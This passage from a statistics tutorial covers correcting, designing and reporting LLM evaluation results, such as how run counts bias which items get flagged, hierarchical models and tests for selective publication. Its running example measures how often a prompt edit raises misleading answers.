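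It is less certain that the corrected lists are more accurate. To check this, Young and colleagues compared sequencing and microarray results for the same liver and kidney samples. GOseq recovered more of the microarray categories than the standard test (p = 0.067). They calculated this p-value with a binomial distribution, which treats categories as independent. Many categories share genes, so the evidence is probably weaker than it would be if they were independent.

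### Length as a covariate

Mi and colleagues get much the same correction from an ordinary logistic regression. For gene $i$, let $x_i$ measure how significant its change was and let $L_i$ be its length. The model for the probability $p_i$ that the gene belongs to a given category is

$$\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}=\beta_0+\beta_1x_i+\beta_2\log L_i$$

and the test is whether $\beta_1$ is zero. Without the last term, length is a confounder, because it is related both to significance and to membership of the category. Such relationships are common. In the prostate cancer data, 44.7% of the 4,249 categories with at least ten genes had a significant association with length.

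Given the same flags, the regression found 486 of 3,966 categories to be enriched and GOseq found 492. The correlation between their p-values was 0.85. In a simulation with no enriched categories, both methods gave the expected spread of p-values.

The regression can also use p-values instead of a yes-or-no flag for significance. This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but the result then also reflects how strong the effects are. Mi and colleagues simulated six categories with the same share of changed genes but different sizes of change. The regression ranked the categories by size of change when it used p-values, while with flags it put all six near the top but did not order them reliably. An evaluator who wants to know whether an edit affects financial scenarios *more often* should therefore use flags.

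For a suite, it is more natural to make the flag the outcome:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{item } j \text{ flagged})}{1-P(\text{item } j \text{ flagged})}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{financial}_j+\beta_2\log n_j$$

where $n_j$ is the number of runs per condition. Without the last term, the odds of a flag are about three times as high for financial scenarios as for health scenarios. With it, the ratio is about 1. When there are only two run counts, the researcher can see the same thing by comparing the products separately within chats and within agent tasks.

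### Choosing the covariate

The covariate has to measure how detectable a change would be, and it must not depend on the test's result. The number of runs and the number of steps in a task both qualify if the evaluator fixes them in advance. Power calculated from the observed effect does not qualify, because it is at least 50% for every flagged item and below 50% for every unflagged one. It would therefore predict the flags perfectly and leave no variation for the item's category to explain.

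Chance errors in the base rate cause a similar problem. If the runs without the added sentence happen to include few misleading answers, the measured base rate is too low and the estimated effect too high, so the same error affects both the covariate and the flag. She can avoid this by measuring base rates in separate runs. From those rates and the run counts, she can calculate each item's power to detect one fixed effect, say 10 points, and use that as a single covariate.

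GOseq's flexible curve needs more items than most test suites have. Young and colleagues fitted it to thousands of genes, but 60 items can support perhaps one straight-line term or a split into two or three groups. A curve that can only rise would also be wrong for base rates, because power can be lowest in the middle of the range.

Adjusting for a covariate can't help if the covariate coincides with the category. In the comparison of chats with agent tasks, the number of runs differs only between the two categories, so the regression can't separate the effect of run count from that of category. GOseq would still produce an answer, but its curve would reproduce the two flagging rates and attribute the whole difference to run counts, whatever effect the sentence had.

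The researcher can solve this particular problem by drawing 32 of each chat's 200 runs at random and repeating the significance tests. She would then expect about 13 flags in each group. This method resembles the 250-base test in genomics. Both discard data, but she can repeat the draw many times and average the counts.

### When adjustment removes a real effect

Suppose instead that every item has 32 runs per condition, and that the sentence raises deception by 10 points in the chats and 25 points in the agent tasks. She would now expect to flag 13 chats and 52 agent tasks, and the difference is real. If she adjusts for the number of steps, because longer tasks offer more chances to misbehave, this difference will largely disappear.

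Young and colleagues warn that GOseq removes any true biological trend with gene length as well as the technical one. They find it hard to imagine a biological trend of comparable size, and none appeared in the microarray data. An AI evaluator has no similar reason to assume that a trend with task length is only technical.

Adjusting for the number of runs is safe, because running a scenario more often does not change how the model behaves in it. Steps and base rates are features of the scenario, and the sentence may truly have more effect in scenarios with certain features. For steps and base rates, she should report the comparison with and without adjustment and say what quantity each result describes.

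### Estimating the share of affected items

Another approach treats the significance test like a medical test that misses some cases and raises some false alarms. If the sentence affects a share $\pi$ of the items, the expected flagged share is

$$F=\pi\times\text{power}+(1-\pi)\,\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate, usually 5%. Solving for $\pi$ gives

$$\pi=\frac{F-\alpha}{\text{power}-\alpha}$$

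Rogan and Gladen published this estimator in 1978 for measuring how common a disease is. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a study in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. The test detects 94.1% of infections and gives a negative result for 96.9% of uninfected people, so the corrected figure is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, mainly because the 96.9% was estimated from only 32 people.

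If the test is valid, the researcher knows the false-positive rate because she chose it. She should use the uncorrected flags here, since the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold depends on the results. She doesn't know the power, which depends on the true effect. The expected flagged shares in her suite are 51.6% of chats and 12.6% of agent tasks, and the table shows what they imply for different assumed effects.

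| Assumed effect on affected items | Estimated share of chats affected | Estimated share of agent tasks affected |
|---|---|---|
| 8 points | 151% | 158% |
| 10 points | 100% | 100% |
| 15 points | 58% | 44% |
| 20 points | 50% | 25% |

The estimator removes the false difference between the groups at 10 points, the correct value. At 20 points, the estimated effect of the sentence is twice as common in chats as in agent tasks. We can't tell which row is right from the flagged shares alone.

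Edwards and colleagues explain that an impossible value means the assumed accuracy of the test doesn't fit the observed share, and they advise leaving such assumptions out of a sensitivity analysis. The chats give good evidence against an effect of 8 points, because 151% is about three standard errors above 100%. For the agent tasks, the standard error is 69 points, so 158% could easily be due to chance. *Estimating cutoff values for diagnostic tests to achieve target specificity* replaces negative estimates with zero, which gives a usable number but would keep an evaluator from seeing that the assumed accuracy doesn't fit.

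Even when the correct effect is used, the estimate for agent tasks has a standard error of 44 points, compared with 11 for chats. This is because the estimator divides by the gap between power and the false-positive rate, which is less than 8 points for agent tasks. The estimator is therefore least reliable for the noisy items that most need correction.

It also assumes that the sentence has one fixed effect on some items and none on the rest. If she has all the estimates, she can check their average and their spread. The average is about 10 points in each group, but an effect of 10 points on every chat and an effect of 20 points on half of them would both give that average and nearly the same number of flags. The standard deviation of the estimates distinguishes the two cases, since it would be 5 points in the first and about 11 in the second.

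### Modelling all the results at once

A hierarchical model uses the average and the spread of all the estimates, and needs no flags. For item $j$ in category $k$, with estimate $y_j$ and standard error $s_j$, a simple version is

$$y_j\sim N(\theta_j,\,s_j^2),\qquad \theta_j\sim N(m_k,\,\tau_k^2)$$

The first part describes chance error around the item's true effect $\theta_j$. The second describes how true effects vary around the category average $m_k$, where $\tau_k$ measures the variation between items. Fitting both parts together gives shrunken estimates for single items, along with the category averages needed for this comparison.

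In the original 200-item suite, the average effect has a standard error of 0.5 points for chats and 1.25 for agent tasks, so the difference between the averages has a 95% interval of about ±2.6 points. If the true effect were 15 points on agent tasks and 10 on chats, the gap would be nearly four standard errors, and she would almost certainly detect it by comparing the averages. The flagged list would contain 22 agent tasks instead of 13, still far fewer than the 52 chats, so from the list alone she would draw the opposite conclusion.

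The model can also estimate how common an effect is without testing items individually. If true effects on agent tasks have a mean of 10 points and a standard deviation $\tau$ of 5, about 84% of the tasks have a true effect above 5 points. This figure assumes that the effects are normally distributed, and it depends on $\tau$, which is hard to estimate from noisy items. Given the uncertainty described earlier, the share could be between about 72% and 100%.

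With 100 items per category, plain averages of the estimates would answer the main question as well as the hierarchical model does. The hierarchical model is more useful when data are sparse. *DEPART* (2026), a study of language models' accuracy across languages, uses one because many combinations of language and benchmark had only a single observation, and a separate estimate for every combination would overfit those with the least data.

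It also separates kinds of variation that an average doesn't show. NIST, the US standards agency, fitted such models to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks. According to its *New Report* (2026), the language models averaged about 83% on both of two reasoning tasks, one about reading tables and the other about logical fallacies. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their performance varied more between questions. NIST says the statistical models require more assumptions than simple averages, but provide some ways to check them.

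#### Building the model

The statistical model must include items as well as categories. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) found that comparisons between language models became more precise with a term for each question within its category, because this term matches the models' answers to the same question. A term for the category alone doesn't match them, and it hardly improved precision.

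A statistical model should let each item have its own effect as well as its own base rate. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested whether telling a language model that it was under evaluation changed its refusals, and fitted a statistical model with varying base rates to 20 items. This gave a narrower interval than a method that makes weaker assumptions about the items. The paper attributes the difference partly to the statistical model's structure and partly to the approximation used to fit it. Leaving out variation in the effect can also make an interval too narrow.

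The choice of scale also affects comparisons, particularly for rare behaviours. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* analysed safety verdicts by three grading models on 141 items, and 94% of the verdicts were "safe". Disagreement between graders about particular items accounted for 44% of the variation in probabilities but 87% in log-odds. Researchers should therefore choose between percentage points and log-odds before comparing how much categories vary.

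### Two applications to language models

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents software from the UK AI Security Institute for such models. In one demonstration, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The statistical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, and placed its overall performance midway between them. A simple average over all answers would be about 78%, because most of the questions were about reasoning.

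With so many questions, the assumptions hardly affected the estimates, but in a small suite they could matter. A Bayesian model needs a prior, which states how plausible each value is before the data come in. The prior in this demonstration favoured differences between domains of around 0.1 in log-odds, while the actual gap was about 1.8. If the spread were fixed at 0.1 and each domain had only 20 questions, the model would give a domain's own results a weight of less than 5% and almost erase the difference. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model. An evaluator with few items should also report how the category comparison changes under a wider prior.

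Their rule declares two results equivalent when one 95% interval lies entirely inside the other, which is risky when categories differ in noise. With only five agent tasks, the interval for their average effect would extend about 11 points each way. It could easily contain the narrow interval for the chats even if the true averages differed by 8 points. An interval for the *difference* between the averages would show this uncertainty.

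*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint test of AI agents in which government institutes from several countries used HiBayES. Two models, identified only as E and F, attempted hacking exercises from two benchmarks, Intercode CTF and the much harder Cybench. The testers varied the prompt, the available tools, the token limit and the temperature, which controls the randomness of the output. They then fitted one statistical model to the results, with tasks grouped by benchmark.

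The choice of benchmark had the largest effect on success. Higher temperature reduced Model E's success, but the analysis found no significant effect of changing the prompt or removing single tools. Seah and colleagues call this somewhat unexpected. Because the analysis included every condition, readers also learn which changes made little difference.

Another part of the same report compares raw success rates and concludes that structured prompts reduced performance, especially on Intercode. For example, a prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered Model E's success from 67.5% to 62.0% on Intercode and from 10.5% to 9.0% on Cybench. The hierarchical analysis can't show whether the prompt effect really differs between benchmarks, because it estimated one overall effect rather than one for each benchmark. To compare categories, an evaluator has to let the effect of the edit vary by category.

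The unit of measurement also explains much of the apparent contrast. In percentage points, Model E's fall was nearly four times as large on Intercode as on Cybench, where a success rate near 10% had little room to fall. In log-odds, it was only about 1.4 times as large. The report suggests task complexity as the likely reason for the stronger effect on Intercode, but that explanation is hardly needed for this example.

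Some test suites are too small for a hierarchical model. *WorkWorlds* (2026), an evaluation of office agents, had only eight tasks, too few to estimate how much tasks vary. It instead estimated the average difference between conditions with a method that allows for correlated results within a task, then repeated the analysis leaving out one task at a time. Repeating the analysis this way is worth copying for any category with only a few items.

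### When the unflagged results were never published

A reader who has only the flagged results can't fit the hierarchical model above, but may still be able to adjust the comparison. GOseq and the regression with flags need the full list of tested genes, their lengths and categories, and which ones the test flagged, but not the estimates for unflagged genes. If an evaluation suite is public and the paper states the number of runs for every item, a reader can identify the unflagged items by elimination and adjust for runs in the same way. The estimator for the share of affected items needs only the number of items tested and flagged in each category and enough information to calculate power for a range of assumed effects.

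None of these corrections works if the paper doesn't report how many items it tested, because 13 flagged agent tasks could be most of a small category or a tiny part of a large one. The sizes of the flagged effects can't replace that number, since on noisy items they hardly depend on the true effect.

When the standard errors are available, a reader can also put limits on the category averages. Every unflagged estimate must lie within 1.96 standard errors of zero, which is 9.8 points for a chat and 24.5 for an agent task. Combined with the flagged estimates, this puts the average of all 100 chat estimates between about 2 and 12 points, whatever the missing values were. For the agent tasks, the range is −18 to 25 points. From the published list, a reader could therefore conclude that the sentence raises deception in the chats on average, but not whether it raises or lowers it in the agent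 tasks. A hierarchical model that used these limits in place of the missing estimates would give narrower ranges, but it would have to assume a distribution of true effects.

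## How should an evaluation be designed and reported, and how can a reader check it?

In the 200-item suite, chats outnumbered agent tasks on the flagged list because the researcher ran each chat about six times as often as each agent task. Dividing the runs differently would have prevented this, but the best division depends on what she wants to find out.

### The target and the smallest effect that matters

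The evaluator's target may be the effect in a single scenario, the difference between two kinds of scenario, or the suite average. Before she sees any results, she should write down the smallest effect that would change a decision, such as a rise of 10 points. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 2.8 standard errors, so to detect a 10-point rise she needs enough runs to bring the standard error for her target down to about 3.6 points.

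| Target | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| One agent task | 12.5 points | 35 points |
| One chat | 5 points | 14 points |
| Average of the 100 agent tasks | 1.25 points | 3.5 points |
| Average of the 100 chats | 0.5 points | 1.4 points |
| Difference between the two averages | 1.35 points | 3.8 points |

She had plenty of runs to compare these chats with these agent tasks, but far too few to list the affected scenarios. If she can't do 392 runs per condition on every item, she can still publish the comparison and treat the flagged items only as leads to investigate.

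### Dividing runs between items

A fair list of affected scenarios requires the same detection power on every scenario tested. If the added sentence changes a scenario's rate $p$ only slightly, the standard error of the difference is about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$, where $n$ is the number of runs per condition. Keeping the standard error equal across scenarios therefore requires $n$ to be proportional to $p(1-p)$. The evaluator can estimate $p$ from a small pilot. The table gives the runs per condition for a standard error of 5 percentage points.

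| Base rate | $p(1-p)$ | Runs if the rate hardly changes | Runs if the rate rises by 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 38 | 70 |
| 20% | 0.16 | 128 | 148 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 200 | 196 |

The last column is safer for rare behaviours, because a rise from 5% to 15% nearly doubles the variance.

This rule equalizes power for a change of a given number of percentage points. If she instead expects the sentence to multiply the odds by the same factor on every item, the change in percentage points is roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, and the number of runs should be inversely proportional to $p(1-p)$. The 5% item then needs about five times as many runs as the 50% item, rather than about a fifth as many. She therefore has to choose between percentage points and odds before she divides the runs.

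A pilot with no misleading answers in 10 runs would give $p(1-p)=0$, and so no further runs. Adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure avoids this. The estimated rate becomes 1 in 12, and the simple rule then gives about 61 runs per condition. She should also leave the pilot runs out of the final estimates. If a rare behaviour appears even less often than usual in the pilot, the item gets fewer new runs, so the unrepresentative pilot runs would make up a larger share of the total.

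Dividing runs evenly across items estimates the suite average nearly as precisely as any other division. With equal numbers of items at the three base rates above, the best division would lower the standard error by only about 5%.

### More items or more runs?

For a claim about scenarios in general, a fixed number of runs is best spread over as many items as possible, but someone has to write and check each new item. If a new item costs as much as $K$ pairs of runs (one with the sentence and one without), the most economical number of runs per condition on each item is

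$$n=\frac{\sigma}{\tau}\sqrt{K}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is about 0.5 for rates near 50% and $\tau$ is the between-item variation. With $K=50$ and $\tau$ at 15 points, this gives 33 runs. Beyond that, she should spend the money on new items. If $\tau$ is only 5 points, the figure is 100 runs.

New items help less if they resemble the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this on GSM-Symbolic, a mathematics benchmark with many variants of each problem template. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems were 10 variants of each of 10 templates. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and 51% of the time with 10.

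The classical formula for this loss multiplies the variance by $1+(V-1)\rho$, where $V$ is the number of variants per template and $\rho$ is the correlation between variants of the same template. Qiu estimates $\rho$ at 0.74, so 100 problems from 10 templates are worth about 13 independent ones. The loss was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, where 40 tasks from two repositories were worth about 26 randomly chosen tasks. Public results from 10 earlier systems predicted this loss to within 3% for a typical new system, so evaluators may not need to run their own pilot. Qiu's figures are for a model's score, but planning a prompt experiment requires knowing how much the *effect* of the edit varies between templates.

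Ratings also carry less independent information when they come from the same graders. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled human ratings of social media comments to find how many were needed to show that one simulated model was less accurate than another. They needed 500 ratings when they ignored which raters had labelled the same comments, and 2,500 when they took this into account.

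### Pairing and averaging

An evaluator usually can't add items to a public benchmark. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of noise in this situation. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from which questions are in the benchmark.

Averaging many answers per question reduces only prediction noise. A paired analysis subtracts two models' scores question by question, which removes much of the data noise because similar models tend to find the same questions hard. Wang gives typical figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems:

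| Analysis | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 12 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2 to 4 points |

These are thresholds for significance at the 5% level. For 80% power, the true difference would have to be about 1.4 times the threshold.

Wang found that prediction noise was usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons. On the mathematics benchmark MATH500, it was about twice as large. At that ratio, going from one answer per question to four cuts the total standard error by 37%. Going from four to 16 cuts it by only another 21%, because extra answers don't reduce the data noise.

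The sales experiment is already paired across items, because it runs each scenario with and without the sentence. Within one scenario, the runs in the two conditions are independent and cannot be paired, so only more runs can make the estimate for a single item more precise.

### Intervals for small samples

When a scenario produces no misleading answers in 30 runs under either condition, the usual formula gives an interval from 0 to 0, as if the researcher had proved that the sentence has no effect.

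Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small evaluations to test intervals from the usual formula, which is justified by the central limit theorem (CLT). Even with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Two alternatives worked well with small samples. One is the Wilson interval, which common statistics software includes. The other initially assumes that all rates are equally plausible, so after $S$ successes in $N$ runs the rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters $1+S$ and $1+N-S$.

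For the scenario with no misleading answers, the researcher can calculate a Beta distribution for each condition and then the distribution of their difference. The 95% interval is about −9 to 9 points, so a rise of 5 points is still quite possible.

### The resolution ratio

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, proposes publishing the ratio of the actual sample size to the size required for 80% power:

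$$q=\frac{N}{N^*},\qquad N^*=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{d^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of questions, $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the question-by-question difference between two models, and $d$ is the gap in their average scores. Kotawala calls a gap resolved if $q$ is at least 1. Among 40 comparisons of open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, 11 were unresolved. These included every gap of 2 points or less and no gap above 5 points. On MMLU-Pro, 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models in the top ten were unresolved, even with 12,032 questions.

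If $d$ is the observed gap, $q$ is at least 1 exactly when the gap is at least 2.8 standard errors. Kotawala acknowledges that $q$ computed this way adds no information to the p-value of a single comparison. One gap of 0.46 points had a p-value of 0.049 and a $q$ of about 0.5.

Keeping only the resolved results applies a stricter significance filter. In the 200-item suite, about 21 chats and 2 agent tasks would pass, and their positive estimates would average 17 and 40 points respectively, although the true effect is 10 points on every item. Kotawala proposes the ratio as a diagnostic and does not use it to select results, but a column of "resolved" marks would encourage readers to do so.

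The ratio is more useful when the evaluator fixes $d$ in advance. For an effect of 10 points, each chat has 200 of the 392 runs it needs per condition, so $q$ is 0.51. Each agent task has only 32 runs, so $q$ is 0.08. These values don't depend on the results, and a reader can see from them that the list favours chats.

Treating MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects as a sample of possible subjects raises Kotawala's count of unresolved gaps on the benchmark from 4 to 6. The models in fourth and fifth place differ by 6.6 points, mostly because of a few subjects. Resolving that gap takes 432 questions if all questions are independent, and 13,621 after correcting for subjects. The correction is right for a claim about academic subjects in general, but isn't needed to tell which model is better at this mix of subjects. Qiu found the same distinction on MATH-500, where ordinary 95% intervals contained the true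 score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from sample to sample, and 99% when the mix was fixed.

### What to publish

The researcher should publish a result for every item she tested, flagged or not. Four rows of her table might look like this:

| Item | Runs per condition | Misleading runs without the sentence | Misleading runs with it | Difference | Standard error | Flagged |
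|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat 17 | 200 | 82 | 110 | 14.0 points | 4.9 points | Yes |
| Chat 52 | 200 | 92 | 104 | 6.0 points | 5.0 points | No |
| Agent task 8 | 32 | 12 | 22 | 31.3 points | 11.8 points | Yes |
| Agent task 31 | 32 | 15 | 19 | 12.5 points | 12.4 points | No |

With the counts, a reader can recalculate everything else, shrink the estimates or fit a hierarchical model.

She also needs to state the selection rule, including the significance threshold, any correction for multiple tests, any minimum size of change, which items she excluded, and whether she added runs after looking at the results. She should say which of these decisions she made before seeing the data.

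JudgeSense, which tested 25 grading models on reworded instructions, is a good example of such reporting. Bellibatlu and colleagues publish an estimate and an interval for every combination of grader and task that had enough data, along with the graders' individual decisions. Thirty-six results were each smaller than their own minimum detectable effect (a resolution ratio below 1). Bellibatlu and colleagues call these results "uninformative rather than null" and base their main claims on averages over graders instead.

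Seven of the 25 graders being averaged come from one developer and are likely to share weaknesses, so Bellibatlu and colleagues calculate standard errors that allow for similarity between graders from the same developer. They had declared that a loss of agreement below 2 points would not matter in practice. The loss from rewording was clearly above 2 points when graders judged summary coherence or factual accuracy, but not when they chose the preferred response or the relevant passage. Treating all graders as independent would have made the standard errors 1.4 to 1.6 times smaller, and the loss would have been clearly above 2 points on all four tasks.

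They learned this from a mistake in an earlier version, which used three graders from one developer and concluded that the task matters more than the choice of grader. They have withdrawn that claim. They also disclose that they chose the 2-point threshold after seeing the first grader's results, so a reader can give the threshold less weight.

Published evaluations usually include much less detail. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) propose a common record for evaluation results, based on a review of 52 papers and interviews with 12 practitioners and policy specialists. Evaluators would use it to document the design, the preparations (including pilots and holdouts), the execution, the availability of data, and how others can reproduce the result. When they applied the cards to about 100,000 public results, 96.5% of the reported combinations of model, benchmark and metric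 lacked at least one basic setting needed for reproduction, such as the temperature or the prompt template. 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

The cards trace each score down to a subset of a benchmark, such as the algebra questions in a mathematics test, but a reader needs results for individual items to correct for the significance filter. One of the repositories that supply the cards already accepts item-level results.

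### Three checks for a reader

Suppose a paper reports 12 scenarios, each with 30 runs per condition, and finds significant results in 11. If a rise of 20 points is about the most one could expect, power is around 35%, and 11 or more significant results would occur in about one in 13,000 such studies. Either the true effects are much larger, the paper omits results, or the researchers deliberately chose scenarios with large effects, which is fine if they say so.

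The expected effect has to come from outside the paper. A reader who took it from the significant estimates, which average 33 points here, would calculate a power of about 75%. At that power, the probability of 11 or more significant results out of 12 is about 15%, which is too high to raise suspicion.

A plot of the estimates against their standard errors can show whether the results were filtered for significance. In a complete set of results, the points spread out more as the standard error grows, but they stay centred on the same average if precise and noisy items have similar true effects. After filtering, no points remain within 1.96 standard errors of zero, and the positive estimates increase with the standard error.

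With yes-or-no outcomes, such a slope can appear even when no results were filtered out. If two items start at a base rate of 2% and one rises to 4% and the other to 22%, the larger rise has a standard error almost twice as large at the same number of runs. Plotting the estimates against $1/\sqrt{n}$ avoids this problem, but works only if the number of runs differs between items. A slope may also reflect a real difference, for instance if the sentence has more effect in agent tasks, which get fewer runs because they are expensive.

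Finally, a reader should check whether the unflagged items had a fair chance of being flagged, which requires only the number of runs. With $n$ runs per condition, the minimum detectable effect for one item is at most about $198/\sqrt{n}$ points, or 36 points for 30 runs and 14 for 200. If one category has many more runs per item than another, the reader should ignore any comparison of how many items were flagged in each.

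### Tests for selective publication

Statisticians have built formal tests from similar ideas. Some check whether noisier studies report larger estimates, some whether more results are significant than expected given the studies' power, and some whether the number of results drops suddenly just below the significance threshold.

Schimmack (2026), in *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection*, simulated literatures missing 70% of their non-significant results and tried six tests for publication bias on them. Selection was either abrupt, depending only on significance, or gradual, depending on a study's power. None of the tests had acceptable power on average; the table shows the two best. The selection model assumes normally distributed true effects and estimates how much less likely non-significant results are to be published than significant ones. Z-curve uses only the significant results. If many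 of them barely passed the threshold, the studies probably had low power and should also have produced many non-significant results.

| False positives among significant results | Number of results | Selection model, abrupt | Z-curve, abrupt | Selection model, gradual | Z-curve, gradual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 77% | 43% | 37% | 46% |
| None | 1,000 | 95% | 83% | 67% | 74% |
| 40% | 100 | 36% | 11% | 7% | 5% |
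| 40% | 1,000 | 43% | 31% | 10% | 27% |

With 100 results, gradual selection and many false positives, both tests detected the missing results about 5% of the time, which is how often a test at the 5% level would report missing results when there were none. An evaluation paper with 60 items would usually provide even less data.

Schimmack recommends estimating how many results could be missing, with an interval, instead of testing whether any are. In his simulations, z-curve's 95% intervals contained the true value 97% of the time, while the selection model's contained it only about half the time. He helped develop z-curve, and the simulations follow a design that he and a colleague used to validate it, so an independent comparison would be valuable. But his finding that the tests have low power applies to his own method too.

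Such an interval can be very wide. For 862 results on social priming (the claim that subtle cues influence people's behaviour), z-curve's interval was compatible both with no missing results and with 86% of the non-significant ones missing. A paper that passes a test for selective publication may therefore still have left out most of its non-significant results. For an evaluation suite, a reader can often do better by counting the reported items than by running a statistical test. If the suite has 200 items and the paper reports 60, 140 results are missing.
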